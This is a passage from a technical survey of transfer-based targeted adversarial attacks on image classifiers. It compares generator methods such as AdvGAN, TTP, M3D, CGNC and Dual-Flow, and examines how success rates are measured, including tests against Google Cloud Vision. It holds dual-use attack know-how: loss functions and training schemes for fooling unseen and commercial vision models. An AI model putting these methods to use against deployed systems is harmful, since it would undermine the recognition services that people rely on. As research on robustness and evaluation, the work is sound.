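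Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, think this averaging makes generators transfer better because the perturbation can't overfit to a single image. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the generator can still overfit to the surrogate, which is the same throughout. Wei and colleagues found that perturbations which work on many images also transfer better between networks, which gives the explanation some support.

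Averaging also changes the effect of cross-entropy. In a per-image attack, taking the sign of the gradient removes the factor 1 − pₜ. In a batch, this factor weights each image, so an image that already reaches the target with probability 0.99 counts about a hundredth as much as one with a probability near zero. Training therefore concentrates on the images where the generator still fails. This may be why cross-entropy has remained a standard loss for generators even though it performs poorly in long per-image runs.

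If the projection clips r, a small change to an out-of-range value leaves δ unchanged, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction for improvement. Yang and colleagues instead use δ = ε · tanh(r), where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Its gradient never reaches zero, although at r = 3 it is only about 1% of its maximum. They credit this projection with part of their improvement over an earlier generator that clips.

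They credit the rest to smoothing the perturbation during training. The earlier generator, from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, applies smoothing afterwards. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this lowered its success rate on Inception-v4 from 57.6% to 31.3% and raised it on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 only from 1.5% to 5.0%. The generator by Yang and colleagues reached 66.9% and 39.7% on the same two models. The generators differ in other ways too, but one trained with smoothing can at least adapt its output to the smoothing.

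### Small changes and realistic images

Baluja and Fischer introduced the approach in 2017 with adversarial transformation networks. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* that the networks' loss combined a re-ranking term, which favours the target class in the classifier's ranking, with the Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original. The distance term penalises every perturbation, however small.

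AdvGAN, the method that Xiao and colleagues introduced, penalises only perturbations longer than a chosen length c. It also adds a discriminator D, the competing network in a GAN, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The full loss is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge,

with each of these terms averaged over the images:

- L_adv = max(highest other logit − target logit, 0)
- L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))
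- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)

The attacker trains D to raise L_GAN and the generator to lower it. Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version of this term, which makes training more stable.

L_adv falls to zero as soon as the target has the highest logit, so it provides no gradient for increasing the lead. That suits attacks on the network the generator was trained against, but it probably hurts transfer, since per-image attacks transferred much better when they kept raising the target's logit long after the surrogate was fooled.

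Xiao and colleagues tested parts of the loss on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. Without the discriminator it was 91.1%, and with a plain distance penalty, similar to that of Baluja and Fischer, it was 86.2%. The gain from the discriminator is odd, because requiring realism restricts what the generator can output. The test also used the network that the generator had trained against, so it doesn't show whether the attack transfers to other networks.

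When the attacker can query the victim model but not inspect it, AdvGAN first trains a copy of it, a process called distillation. In the static version, the attacker sends ordinary images to the victim, trains the copy to give the same outputs, and then trains the generator against the copy. In the dynamic version, the attacker also retrains the copy after each generator update, using the victim's outputs on the newly generated adversarial images.

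| Victim | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

A copy of the victim classifier trained only on ordinary images may agree with the victim on those images but disagree on adversarial ones. The generator then exploits weaknesses that only the copy has. Dynamic distillation corrects the copy on the adversarial images, but it requires queries to the victim during training, so it isn't strictly a transfer attack.

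### Matching photographs of the target class

With cross-entropy, the generator learns about the target class only through the surrogate's score for its label. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that this ties the perturbation to the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ between networks. Their method, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), uses real photographs of the target class instead.

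At each step, the attacker draws a batch of ordinary images and a batch of target photographs. The loss compares the surrogate's output for each perturbed image with its output for a target photograph, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q, this is

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ),

which is zero if the lists are equal. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, so TTP adds the two. Suppose the surrogate gives a real photograph of a grey owl a probability of 0.9 for that class and spreads most of the rest over other birds. Cross-entropy would push the perturbed image towards a probability of 1 for grey owl. TTP pushes it towards the whole pattern, including the small probabilities for other birds.

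TTP also makes an altered copy of each ordinary image, for example by rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. The generator perturbs the copy separately, and a second loss term compares the result with the target photographs in the same way. This favours patterns that survive such alterations.

A third term, which Naseer and colleagues call neighbourhood similarity matching, concerns how the images in a batch relate to one another. The attacker computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every perturbed image i and every perturbed copy j, and stores the results in a table Sˢ. A second table, Sᵗ, holds the similarities between the target photographs. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and the loss penalises differences between the tables, again using the KL divergence in both directions. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that TTP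 did better on victims with architectures similar to the surrogate's, which they take as support for this term. The result also shows that TTP still depends on the surrogate.

None of these terms uses class labels, so the surrogate can be a network trained without labels. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator against a publicly available encoder, a network that turns images into features without assigning classes. The attacker specifies the target with an image, and the loss trains the generator to produce perturbed images whose features resemble those of the target image.

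TTP requires a separate generator for every pair of surrogate and target. The generator's only input is the image to perturb, so its weights have to encode the target. The target photographs all come from one class, and the third term relies on this. The surrogate also stays fixed during training, so a new surrogate requires training a new generator. Ten targets and three surrogates therefore require 30 generators.

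### Training the surrogates as well

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from an upper bound on how often an attack fails:

error on victim ≤ error on surrogate + largest disagreement between any two good classifiers + a minor term.

An adversarial image that the surrogate classifies as the target class can fail on the victim only if the two networks disagree about it. Because the victim is unknown, the bound uses the largest disagreement between any two classifiers that perform well on ordinary images. Most attacks reduce only the error on the surrogate.

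Their method, M3D, is also designed to reduce the disagreement. It uses two surrogates, D₁ and D₂, which start as pretrained networks of the same architecture and are trained further. In each round, the attacker first holds them fixed and updates the generator so that both classify its images as the target class and give similar outputs. The attacker then holds the generator fixed and updates D₁ and D₂ so that they disagree as much as possible on the adversarial images but still classify ordinary images correctly. This last requirement means that M3D, unlike TTP, needs labelled images.

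The bound motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its success. Two networks with the same architecture may not come close to the largest possible disagreement, especially if the victim has a very different architecture. The evidence for M3D is therefore experimental. The table gives targeted success rates for single-target generators at ε = 16. Zhao, Chu and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from the TTP study. GAP is the generator by Poursaeed and colleagues, and CDA is the 2019 cross-domain generator.

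| Surrogate → victim | GAP | CDA | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 15.8% | 16.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 68.4% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 58.9% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 58.5% | 64.6% | 78.2% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% | 94.4% |

The gains are largest with VGG-19 as the surrogate, where the older methods transfer worst. TTP and M3D moved images out of their original class about equally often, so M3D's advantage is in moving them into the chosen class.

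In an ablation, which tests a method with parts removed, Zhao, Chu and colleagues used ResNet-50 surrogates to attack four ordinary networks and one trained on images with altered textures. The average success rate was 66.9% with one fixed surrogate, 70.6% with two trainable ones, and 88.0% once the disagreement term was included. Using two surrogates therefore accounts for a small part of the gain.

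In the same ablation, the version with one fixed surrogate used none of TTP's matching terms, yet it averaged 77.6% on the four ordinary networks, close to TTP's 79.7%. GAP, which also trains with cross-entropy against one fixed surrogate, averaged 64.2%. Much of TTP's lead over GAP may therefore come from differences other than the matching terms, such as the smoothing step that TTP and M3D share.

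M3D still mostly fails against some hardened networks. Its success rate was 7.8% against a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with a small limit on the largest pixel change, and 0.9% against one trained with twice that limit. On Google Cloud Vision, it averaged 38.4% over five target classes, compared with 11.8% for TTP. But the scoring accepted the label "dog" for the target "bulldog", and many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so some dog images might have counted as successes without any attack.

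*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, CVPR 2023) introduces the other dual-discriminator method, the Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack (TTAA). Its discriminators have different tasks. The label discriminator is a classifier, and its loss term is the same two-way KL divergence as in TTP. The feature discriminator takes the outputs of one of the classifier's middle layers and estimates how likely they are to come from a real photograph of the target class. The generator is trained to raise that estimate.

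Wang, Yang and colleagues reason that middle layers respond similarly across networks, but that only the final output, which transfers poorly, determines the label. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives this some independent support, since targeted attacks on intermediate representations consistently transferred better than those on the final logits.

TTAA also sets random squares of the perturbation to zero during training, so the generator can't concentrate the target evidence in one place. The random blocks in the per-image Everywhere attack serve the same purpose. Wang, Yang and colleagues report 95.1% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121. M3D reached 79.5% on the same pair, but differences in test conditions could explain some of the gap.

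The word "discriminator" means something different in almost all of these methods. In AdvGAN it is a network that assesses whether images look real, in TTP it is the fixed surrogate, and in M3D it is either of two surrogates that continue training. Readers can therefore learn little about how an attack works from a phrase such as "a generator with two discriminators".

### One generator for many targets

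A conditional generator takes the target class as an input, and the attacker trains it by drawing a random target for each image. An early example, the multi-target adversarial network (MAN) of 2019, covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with one generator. According to Yang and colleagues, its creators acknowledged that covering so many classes made it difficult for the attacks to transfer to other models.

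Yang and colleagues' C-GSP represents each target class as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that class's position. A small network turns this into a shorter vector, which the generator attaches to the image's features at every position. The rest of the generator then processes the image and target together.

When there are many target classes, Yang and colleagues divide them among several generators. They make each group as diverse as possible because, in their tests, generators trained on similar classes learned more slowly and transferred worse than those trained on diverse ones.

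The method represents each class by the surrogate's final-layer weights for that class and computes a table L of similarities between classes. It then draws groups with a determinantal point process, which chooses a group S with probability proportional to det(L_S), the determinant of the part of L for the classes in S. For two classes with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². A pair with s = 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with s = 0.1 scores 0.99, so the less similar pair is about five times as likely to be chosen. Repeating the draw produces 20 groups of 50 classes, and each group has its own generator.

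Later generators receive more information about the target than its position in a list. Wang and colleagues describe the Semantic Injection Module, which gives the generator an additional image associated with the target. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents CGNC, a method that uses text. It adds the class name to the phrase "a photo of a" and passes the result to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's text encoder returns 512 numbers. The generator uses a compressed version of them while it encodes the image, and the full version in its later layers, where cross-attention combines them with the image features.

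Fang and colleagues removed these parts in turn, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight targets. The full method averaged 65.4% over four victims. Removing cross-attention lowered the average to 59.2%, and also replacing the text with a one-hot vector lowered it to 57.4%. The text alone therefore added less than two points, and cross-attention added about six. No version combined cross-attention with a one-hot vector, so the gain from cross-attention could come from a more capable network rather than from the language information in CLIP's embeddings.

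The version without text or cross-attention is also close in design to C-GSP, for which Yang and colleagues report an average of 47.4% on the same four victims. On this rough comparison, more than half of CGNC's 18-point lead does not come from CLIP. One possible source is the use of altered copies of the training images, as in TTP.

CGNC's reported lead over C-GSP also depends on which C-GSP figures are used. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues list C-GSP at 46.6% on Inception-v4 and 36.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2, but Yang and colleagues had reported 66.9% and 66.6%. Averaged over six victim models, CGNC leads by 10.1 points with the lower figures and 1.7 with the original ones. Fang and colleagues also list Yang and colleagues' DenseNet-201 results under DenseNet-121. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CGNC leads by 11.4 points even with the original figures, so its advantage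 there is more secure.

### What is lost as the number of targets grows

With one generator for eight targets and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP succeeded on 51.1% of images, averaged over six victims. With 20 generators for 50 targets each, the average was 29.1%. The test also changed, from eight fixed classes to the 1,000 assigned ones, so the drop may not be due only to each generator serving more targets.

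A per-image attack can serve as a control because its success on a given target doesn't depend on the number of other targets. Between the same two tests, the logit attack's average success rate fell from 3.2% to 2.0%, a relative drop of 38%, compared with 43% for C-GSP. Rates this low make the comparison unreliable, but the similar drops suggest that many of the assigned targets are harder.

Fang and colleagues kept the protocol closer to constant by adding targets to a single generator. As targets were added, success fell for both C-GSP and CGNC, but it fell more slowly for CGNC when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 200 targets, CGNC's success rate was 14.7 points higher than C-GSP's. They conclude that five CGNC generators with 200 targets each can do about as well as 20 C-GSP generators with 50 each.

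Fine-tuning gives another estimate of how much success is lost when targets share a generator. Fang and colleagues took a trained CGNC generator and continued training it on a single target for five epochs (passes through the training images). At first, this overfitted, and success fell for some classes. They fixed the problem by masking random patches of the perturbation, much as TTAA does. In the table below, fine-tuning for a single target raises CGNC's success by 17.2 points with one surrogate and 10.4 with the other. These gains are upper estimates of the loss from sharing, because the fine-tuned versions also had more training and the masks.

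### A generator built from a diffusion model

Of the methods in this group, *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) loses the least from sharing. It builds on Stable Diffusion, which creates images from text by removing noise in small steps. At each step, the model computes a velocity v, the direction in which to change the current image. Dual-Flow uses two sets of weights to compute v.

The original weights φ first move the photograph part of the way towards noise, from time 0 to time 0.25, in six steps of length d:

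x_{s+d} = x_s + d · v_φ(x_s, s).

Fine-tuned weights θ then bring it back in six steps, with a text description of the target class c as an extra input:

x_{s−d} = x_s − d · v_θ(x_s, s, c).

With the original weights and no text, the reverse process would roughly undo the forward process and return the photograph. Fine-tuning changes the reverse process so that its output moves towards the target class. The attacker then clips the result to within ε of the photograph.

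Training takes place on the way back. At each of the six steps, the attacker estimates the final image by following the current velocity to time 0, clips the estimate to the budget, passes it to the surrogate and updates θ with the cross-entropy loss. The next step starts from the image this step produced, so the model trains on the kind of intermediate images it will process during an attack. Chen and colleagues call this cascading training. They prove that, for sufficiently small steps and smooth functions, an update at one step doesn't raise the loss at the next.

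The table shows average targeted success over six victims at ε = 16. The C-GSP figures are the original ones.

| Generator | Targets served | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 8 | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | 8 | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned | 1 | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Dual-Flow | 8 | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned | 1 | 76.8% | 73.2% |

Chen and colleagues report 76.1% for the last entry, but that average includes the success rate on the surrogate. Fine-tuning Dual-Flow for a single target raises its success rate by less than three points, so sharing one model across eight targets lowers the rate only slightly. Nobody has shown whether this holds for hundreds of targets.

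Dual-Flow transfers better than CGNC, although it fools its own surrogate less often (90.1% against 96.0% with Inception-v3). Its advantage in transfer is larger against networks trained in various ways to be robust. Across six such networks, the average success rate with the Inception-v3 surrogate was 62.3% for Dual-Flow and 28.6% for CGNC.

In ablations, changing the training procedure lowered the success rate. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, a version that adds random noise at time 0.25 and then uses the same kind of step-by-step training reached at most 46.0%, compared with 70.8% for the unmodified method. A version that adds noise at a random time, which is closer to ordinary diffusion training, reached at most 33.0%. In that version, the intermediate images in training no longer match those in the attack. Replacing the clipping in training with a penalty on the distance from the original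 path lowered success to 56.1%.

None of these tests removes the pretrained weights. Stable Diffusion already contains detailed information about what many objects look like, whereas C-GSP's generator learned its patterns through the surrogate. Some of Dual-Flow's lead probably comes from this pretraining.

### Pictures of the target inside the perturbation

Several of these studies gave classifiers the perturbation without the photograph, after rescaling its values from the range −ε to ε to the full pixel scale (about an eightfold stretch at ε = 16). Yang and colleagues found that classifiers other than the surrogate gave the target class an average probability of 0.35 to 0.46 for C-GSP's perturbations, and less than 0.01 for those from a per-image momentum attack. Generators apparently learn to produce features of the target class that other networks recognise.

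Later methods strengthen the effect. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DenseNet-121 classified 53.7% of M3D's perturbations alone as the target, compared with 34.0% for TTP. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the rates were 70.7% for Dual-Flow and 13.1% for CGNC. Chen and colleagues observe that CGNC mostly produces small repeated patterns, while Dual-Flow's perturbations look more like the whole object.

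This supports the idea that generators transfer by adding features that many networks share. But the added features don't need to form a recognisable picture. DenseNet-121 classified 63.0% of CGNC's complete adversarial images as the target class, nearly five times the rate for the perturbations alone.

### Searches inside a generative model

Dual-Flow belongs with the generator-based attacks because the attacker trains its weights in advance and needs no surrogate, loss or gradient to run it on an image. However, it runs its network 12 times for each image, so it doesn't quite fit the definition of a generator-based attack as one that needs a single forward pass.

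*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) is the opposite case. It uses a pretrained generative model but optimises each image separately in that model's latent space, the compressed code from which the model reconstructs images. With Dec for the network that turns a code z into an image, an attack of this type solves

minimise ℓ(fₛ(Dec(z)), t) over z,

usually with a limit on how far the resulting image may be from the original. This makes it a per-image attack, like the latent-code search by Song and colleagues. Chen and colleagues draw the same line when they exclude earlier diffusion-based attacks from the generator group because those attacks rely on iterative optimisation with a classifier's gradients.

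The hybrid could still share one advantage with trained generators, because a search over codes can only reach images that the decoder can produce. This limit may rule out some of the noise-like patterns that work only on one surrogate. If hybrid attacks transfer well, some of the transferability attributed to training generators on many images may instead come from the restricted range of images a generator can output.

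## Measuring success: images, targets, tested models and averages

The targeted success rate of an attack against a victim f is the share of N adversarial images that f assigns to their target classes:

success rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ].

Here x′ᵢ is the i-th adversarial image, tᵢ is its target class, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Experimenters still have to decide which images to use, how to pick the targets, which victim models to test and how to combine the results. Some also change the condition in brackets.

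### What counts as a success

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers targeted and untargeted attacks but gives a success formula only for untargeted ones, with the condition f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label. If that formula is taken literally, any wrong label would count as a success in the targeted tables too.

The benchmark's targeted tables must count only images classified as the target, not every misclassified image. One of the tested models is an adversarially trained network that misclassifies about 40% of the images even under weak untargeted attacks, and it probably gets most of those wrong without any attack. In the targeted tables, every attack but one scores 0.3% or less on this network, which would hardly be possible if the scores included every wrong label.

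The exception is OPS, an attack made for untargeted use. Its scores on the benchmark's five defences range from 36.3% to 70.0% and look like untargeted results entered in the wrong table. They affect its ranking among the nine attacks in its table, where it is third when averaged over all 13 models (37.7%) but fifth over the seven undefended victims (23.7%).

Commercial services make the condition looser, because they return a list of labels instead of one. Google Cloud Vision returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. These confidences don't have to sum to 1, so several labels can qualify at once. Zeng and colleagues, who like Zhao and colleagues accept the target anywhere in the list, report these rates for 100 images built on a robust ResNet-50:

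| Attack | Target appears in the returned list |
|---|---|
| Logit | 6% |
| Logit with Everywhere | 11% |
| CFM | 26% |
| CFM with Everywhere | 47% |

These rates don't show how often the target came first, so they can't be compared with the usual top-1 rates, which count only the highest-scoring label. In one example from CFM with Everywhere, the service returned the target "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89, so at least some successes are not marginal.

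The service's labels also differ from ImageNet's, so both groups treat labels with similar meanings as the same class. This requires a person to decide which labels are similar enough. Ideally, that person wouldn't know which attack had produced the image.

A list rule also needs a baseline, because the target may be in the list before the attack. If the victim already ranks the target second for the original photograph, an attack that does nothing succeeds under a top-5 rule. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids a fixed cut-off in its untargeted tests by also reporting the average rank of the true label. In a targeted test, the target's rank before and after the attack would be just as informative.

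The choice of success condition can hide a difference between attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that the true class was missing from Google's list 51% of the time with both cross-entropy and the logit loss, but the target was present 18% of the time with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy.

### Which images enter the count

Classifiers misclassify some unaltered photographs. An untargeted test can count each of these errors as a successful attack. This rarely happens in a targeted test, because the classifier's error would have to match the chosen target.

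Excluding images that the victim model misclassifies can change the targeted success rate, since those images may be easier to push into the target class. Suppose the model correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs, and an attack reaches the target class on 480 of those and on 150 of the other 200. The attack's success rate is 63% over all images and 60% over the correctly classified ones.

Studies differ in how they choose test images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 images that all four of their networks classified correctly. For the Google test, Zhao and colleagues used 100 images that the service had recognised. Requiring every network to be correct makes each network's score depend on the others, because adding a weak victim network removes the images it misclassifies from the results for all the other victims.

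Even among correctly classified images, some are much easier to attack than others. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, find that images with small objects or weak texture are the most vulnerable. Their measure, object texture intensity, needs no classifier:

OTI(x) = ‖object(x) ⊙ (S ∗ x)‖₁ / (number of values in x).

The function object(x) returns 1 for pixels on the main object and 0 elsewhere. S is the Sobel filter, which responds to edges, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. A low score predicts that an image is easy to attack. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the image's distance from the boundary of its own class. That explanation applies most directly to untargeted attacks, because an image that leaves its own class doesn't necessarily enter the target class. But an experimenter who selects images by hand, or by a rule related to object size, could shift the results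 without changing the attack.

The image format also matters. An attack computes fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. Some studies pass the fractional values directly to the attacked model. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG files before testing, since an attacker would normally have to submit a file.

### How the experimenter picks the targets

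Experimenters use the target labels assigned in the ImageNet-compatible set, random targets, the class with the lowest predicted probability, or the same few classes for every image.

Zeng and colleagues compared random targets with the least likely ones. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, the logit attack's average success rate over four victims fell by a third, from 38.6% on random targets to 25.8% on the least likely ones. The rate for cross-entropy fell by almost half, from 21.1% to 11.3%, and the rate for CFM fell by about a fifth, from 60.9% to 47.9%.

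However, the least likely target isn't always harder to reach than a random one. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, the logit attack scored 2.1% on random targets and 3.0% on the least likely ones. CFM with Everywhere scored 26.8% and 30.2%. This could be partly because a class that one network ranks last for an image may rank higher in another.

Zhao and colleagues varied the target's rank more gradually. The success rates below are for the three losses:

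| Target's rank for the original image | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy places first when the target is the 2nd-ranked class and last when it is the 10th-ranked class, although Weng and colleagues did not reproduce its lead at the 2nd rank when they repeated the experiment. An experiment with only easy targets would miss most of the logit loss's advantage.

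Zeng and colleagues compared per-image attacks with generators on ten fixed classes for which trained generators were already available. This allows a comparison of all three protocols, with Everywhere added to each attack and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table shows averages over the same four victim models.

| Attack with Everywhere | Random targets | Ten fixed targets | Least likely target |
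|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.8% | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Logit | 49.7% | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| SU | 50.7% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Logit calibration | 51.3% | 55.1% | 37.0% |
| SupHigh | 54.0% | 57.9% | 40.6% |
| CFM | 69.8% | 75.5% | 59.1% |

The ten classes are somewhat easier than random ones, by 3 to 6 points. The protocol has a large effect on the success rates of these attacks but hardly changes their order, apart from SU and logit calibration swapping places by 0.2 points on the least likely targets. A generator's success rate on ten fixed classes should therefore not be compared directly with a per-image attack's rate on random ones, even if the tested models are the same.

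Results on universal perturbations give some idea of how much the choice of target classes matters when there are many. Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss to build one pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and on VGG-16 these patterns moved 65.9% of images into the target class. Zeng and colleagues did the same for the first 100 classes and got 64.9%. On DenseNet-121, the averages were 21.8% for all 1,000 classes and 17.5% for the first 100. Both groups tested each pattern on the network they had built it on, so the agreement is weak evidence about transfer.

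### How much of a difference is chance

If an attack succeeds on 70% of 1,000 randomly drawn images, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or 1.45 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on either side, about ±2.8 points.

Zeng and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, the logit attack succeeded on 70.0% of images and logit calibration on 70.8%, a difference of eight images in 1,000. If the two attacks had run on separate samples of 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±4 percentage points, so these totals can't show which attack is better.

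Both attacks ran on the same images, though, and this makes a sharper test possible. Images on which both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of images on which only the logit attack succeeds, and c the number on which only calibration does. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses

z = (c − b) / √(b + c),

and values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The same eight-image difference can come from very different values of b and c:

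| Only logit succeeds (b) | Only calibration succeeds (c) | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 108 | 0.6 |

If b is 0, calibration succeeds on every image where the logit attack does and on eight more, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. If b is 100, the two attacks succeed on quite different images, and the difference could easily be chance. The published totals are the same in all three cases. If authors released the outcome for each image, anyone could run this test without further experiments.

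Sometimes the total success rates are enough to judge a difference. In the Google test with 100 images, Everywhere raised the logit attack's success rate from 6% to 11%. Even in the best case, where it kept all six successes and added five, an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. The improvement for CFM, from 26% to 47%, is convincing even in the worst case, where the two versions never succeed on the same image, because z is still 2.5. The logit loss's lead over cross-entropy on the same service, 18% to 7%, also narrowly passes in the worst case.

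These calculations cover only the variation between images. Many attacks also use random resizing or randomly chosen blocks, so a second run on the same images would give a slightly different success rate. Testing four victim models on the same 1,000 images doesn't give 4,000 independent results, because an image that is easy to attack on one model is often easy to attack on another.

Perturbing 1,000 images towards each of ten target classes produces 10,000 adversarial images but samples only ten targets. If success rates vary between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over ten classes estimates the average over all classes with a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. Using more images per class would barely reduce this error.

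### Which models the experimenter attacks

With ResNet-50 as surrogate, the logit attack has an average success rate of 38.6% over three convolutional networks and the transformer Swin. In further tests by Zeng and colleagues, it averaged 8.2% over three other transformers. The attack and the random-target protocol were the same, so the choice of tested models alone changed the average almost fivefold. Success also varied among the three transformers, from 2.7% on ViT to 6.0% on PiT and 16.0% on Visformer.

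The choice of tested models can also change which attack is more successful. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes ODI, a targeted attack that pastes the image onto randomly chosen 3D objects before computing the gradient, and DeCoWA, which transforms the image and was designed for untargeted attacks. On the three convolutional models, ODI averages 24.7% and DeCoWA 19.2%, but on the four transformers, ODI averages 19.8% and DeCoWA 30.9%.

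A test can also be too easy when the victim models resemble the surrogates. In the test by Zhao and colleagues where the held-out networks resembled some of the surrogates, all three losses reached success rates between 84% and 88%, so high that the test could barely separate them. When no surrogate shared the victim's architecture, the logit loss did much better than the other two.

Defended models create the opposite problem by lowering the average. Apart from OPS, attacks in the benchmark have close to zero targeted success on four of the five defences: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and two methods that clean the image before classification. The fifth, a denoiser called HGD, is often easier to fool than an ordinary transformer. An attack that reached every target on the other nine models and none on those four would average 69.2%, so an average of 40% over all 13 is better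 than it looks. Some competitions instead score an attack by its worst result over the defences, which would give nearly every attack here a score of about zero.

In their untargeted tests, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that the best attack against one defence was often not the best against another. Their example is DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model. It had a strong record against white-box attacks but was vulnerable to some transfer attacks. Separate results for each defence would show differences that a single average for "defended models" would hide.

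A model's name doesn't fully identify it either. The widely used torchvision library has newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, that are harder to fool. Wang and colleagues recommend using them. In their benchmark, the logit attack from ResNet-50 reaches 22.8% on VGG-16, whereas Zhao and colleagues reported 62.7% and Zeng and colleagues 61.9%. The benchmark's attack succeeds on only 57.2% of images even against ResNet-50 itself, although a long targeted attack normally succeeds almost every time on its own surrogate. Newer weights and smaller images may explain some of these low rates. The benchmark also starts from plain momentum by default, so its logit attack may lack the random resizing that helped so much in the earlier studies.

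### How an average can reverse a ranking

The benchmark's averages include the surrogate. For attacks that fit the surrogate well but transfer badly, this can dominate the result. SU succeeds on 100% of images on its surrogate, ResNet-50, and IDAA, the Input-Diversity-based Adaptive Attack, on 34.3%. The published averages put SU ahead. Recomputing them from the benchmark's own figures gives the following:

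| Models included | SU | IDAA |
|---|---|---|
| All 13, as published | 10.8% | 8.7% |
| The 12 victims, without the surrogate | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| The seven undefended victims | 5.4% | 11.3% |

The surrogate alone contributes 7.7 of SU's 10.8 points. IDAA does better than SU on all seven undefended victims, though by only 0.4 points on Visformer. Their ranking should therefore be reversed when they are compared as transfer attacks, with IDAA above SU.

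The distortion grows when an attack uses several surrogates. In the benchmark's targeted ensemble tests, the basic method averages 26.2% and SVRE, which adjusts for differences between the networks' gradients, averages 9.6%. The untargeted ensemble attacks used the four convolutional networks as surrogates. If the targeted ones did too, the averages over the other nine models are 0.3% for the basic method and 3.9% for SVRE. The basic method's higher overall average would then come entirely from its surrogates. SVRE isn't a strong attack either, since about half of its 3.9% comes from a single defence.

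The success rate on the surrogate is still worth reporting in a separate column. A low rate suggests that the optimisation failed or stopped early, while a high rate with low rates on the other models suggests overfitting to the surrogate.

Averages of improvements need similar care, because a large relative gain can be small in absolute terms. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, Everywhere gives the logit attack a fourfold gain with Inception-v3, but this is its smallest gain in percentage points, at 6.3. Its smallest relative gain is with ResNet-50, where it adds 11.1 points. An attacker who wants as many successes as possible would still choose ResNet-50.

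### Alignment with a target and recovery of it

Contrastive encoders such as CLIP learn to turn an image and its caption into similar lists of numbers. An attacker describes the target in words and changes the image until the encoder gives the image and description a high similarity score. Researchers often report only this score, called alignment, as evidence of success, although it is what the attack optimised.

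Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested whether alignment predicts that another model will recognise the target. They distinguish five levels of evidence:

- the attacker's intended target
- alignment in the attacked model
- recognition by an independent model
- effects on later tasks such as captioning
- recognition by people

Success at one level doesn't imply success at the next. In a transfer attack on a classifier, the surrogate model's score measures alignment, and the victim model's label measures independent recognition.

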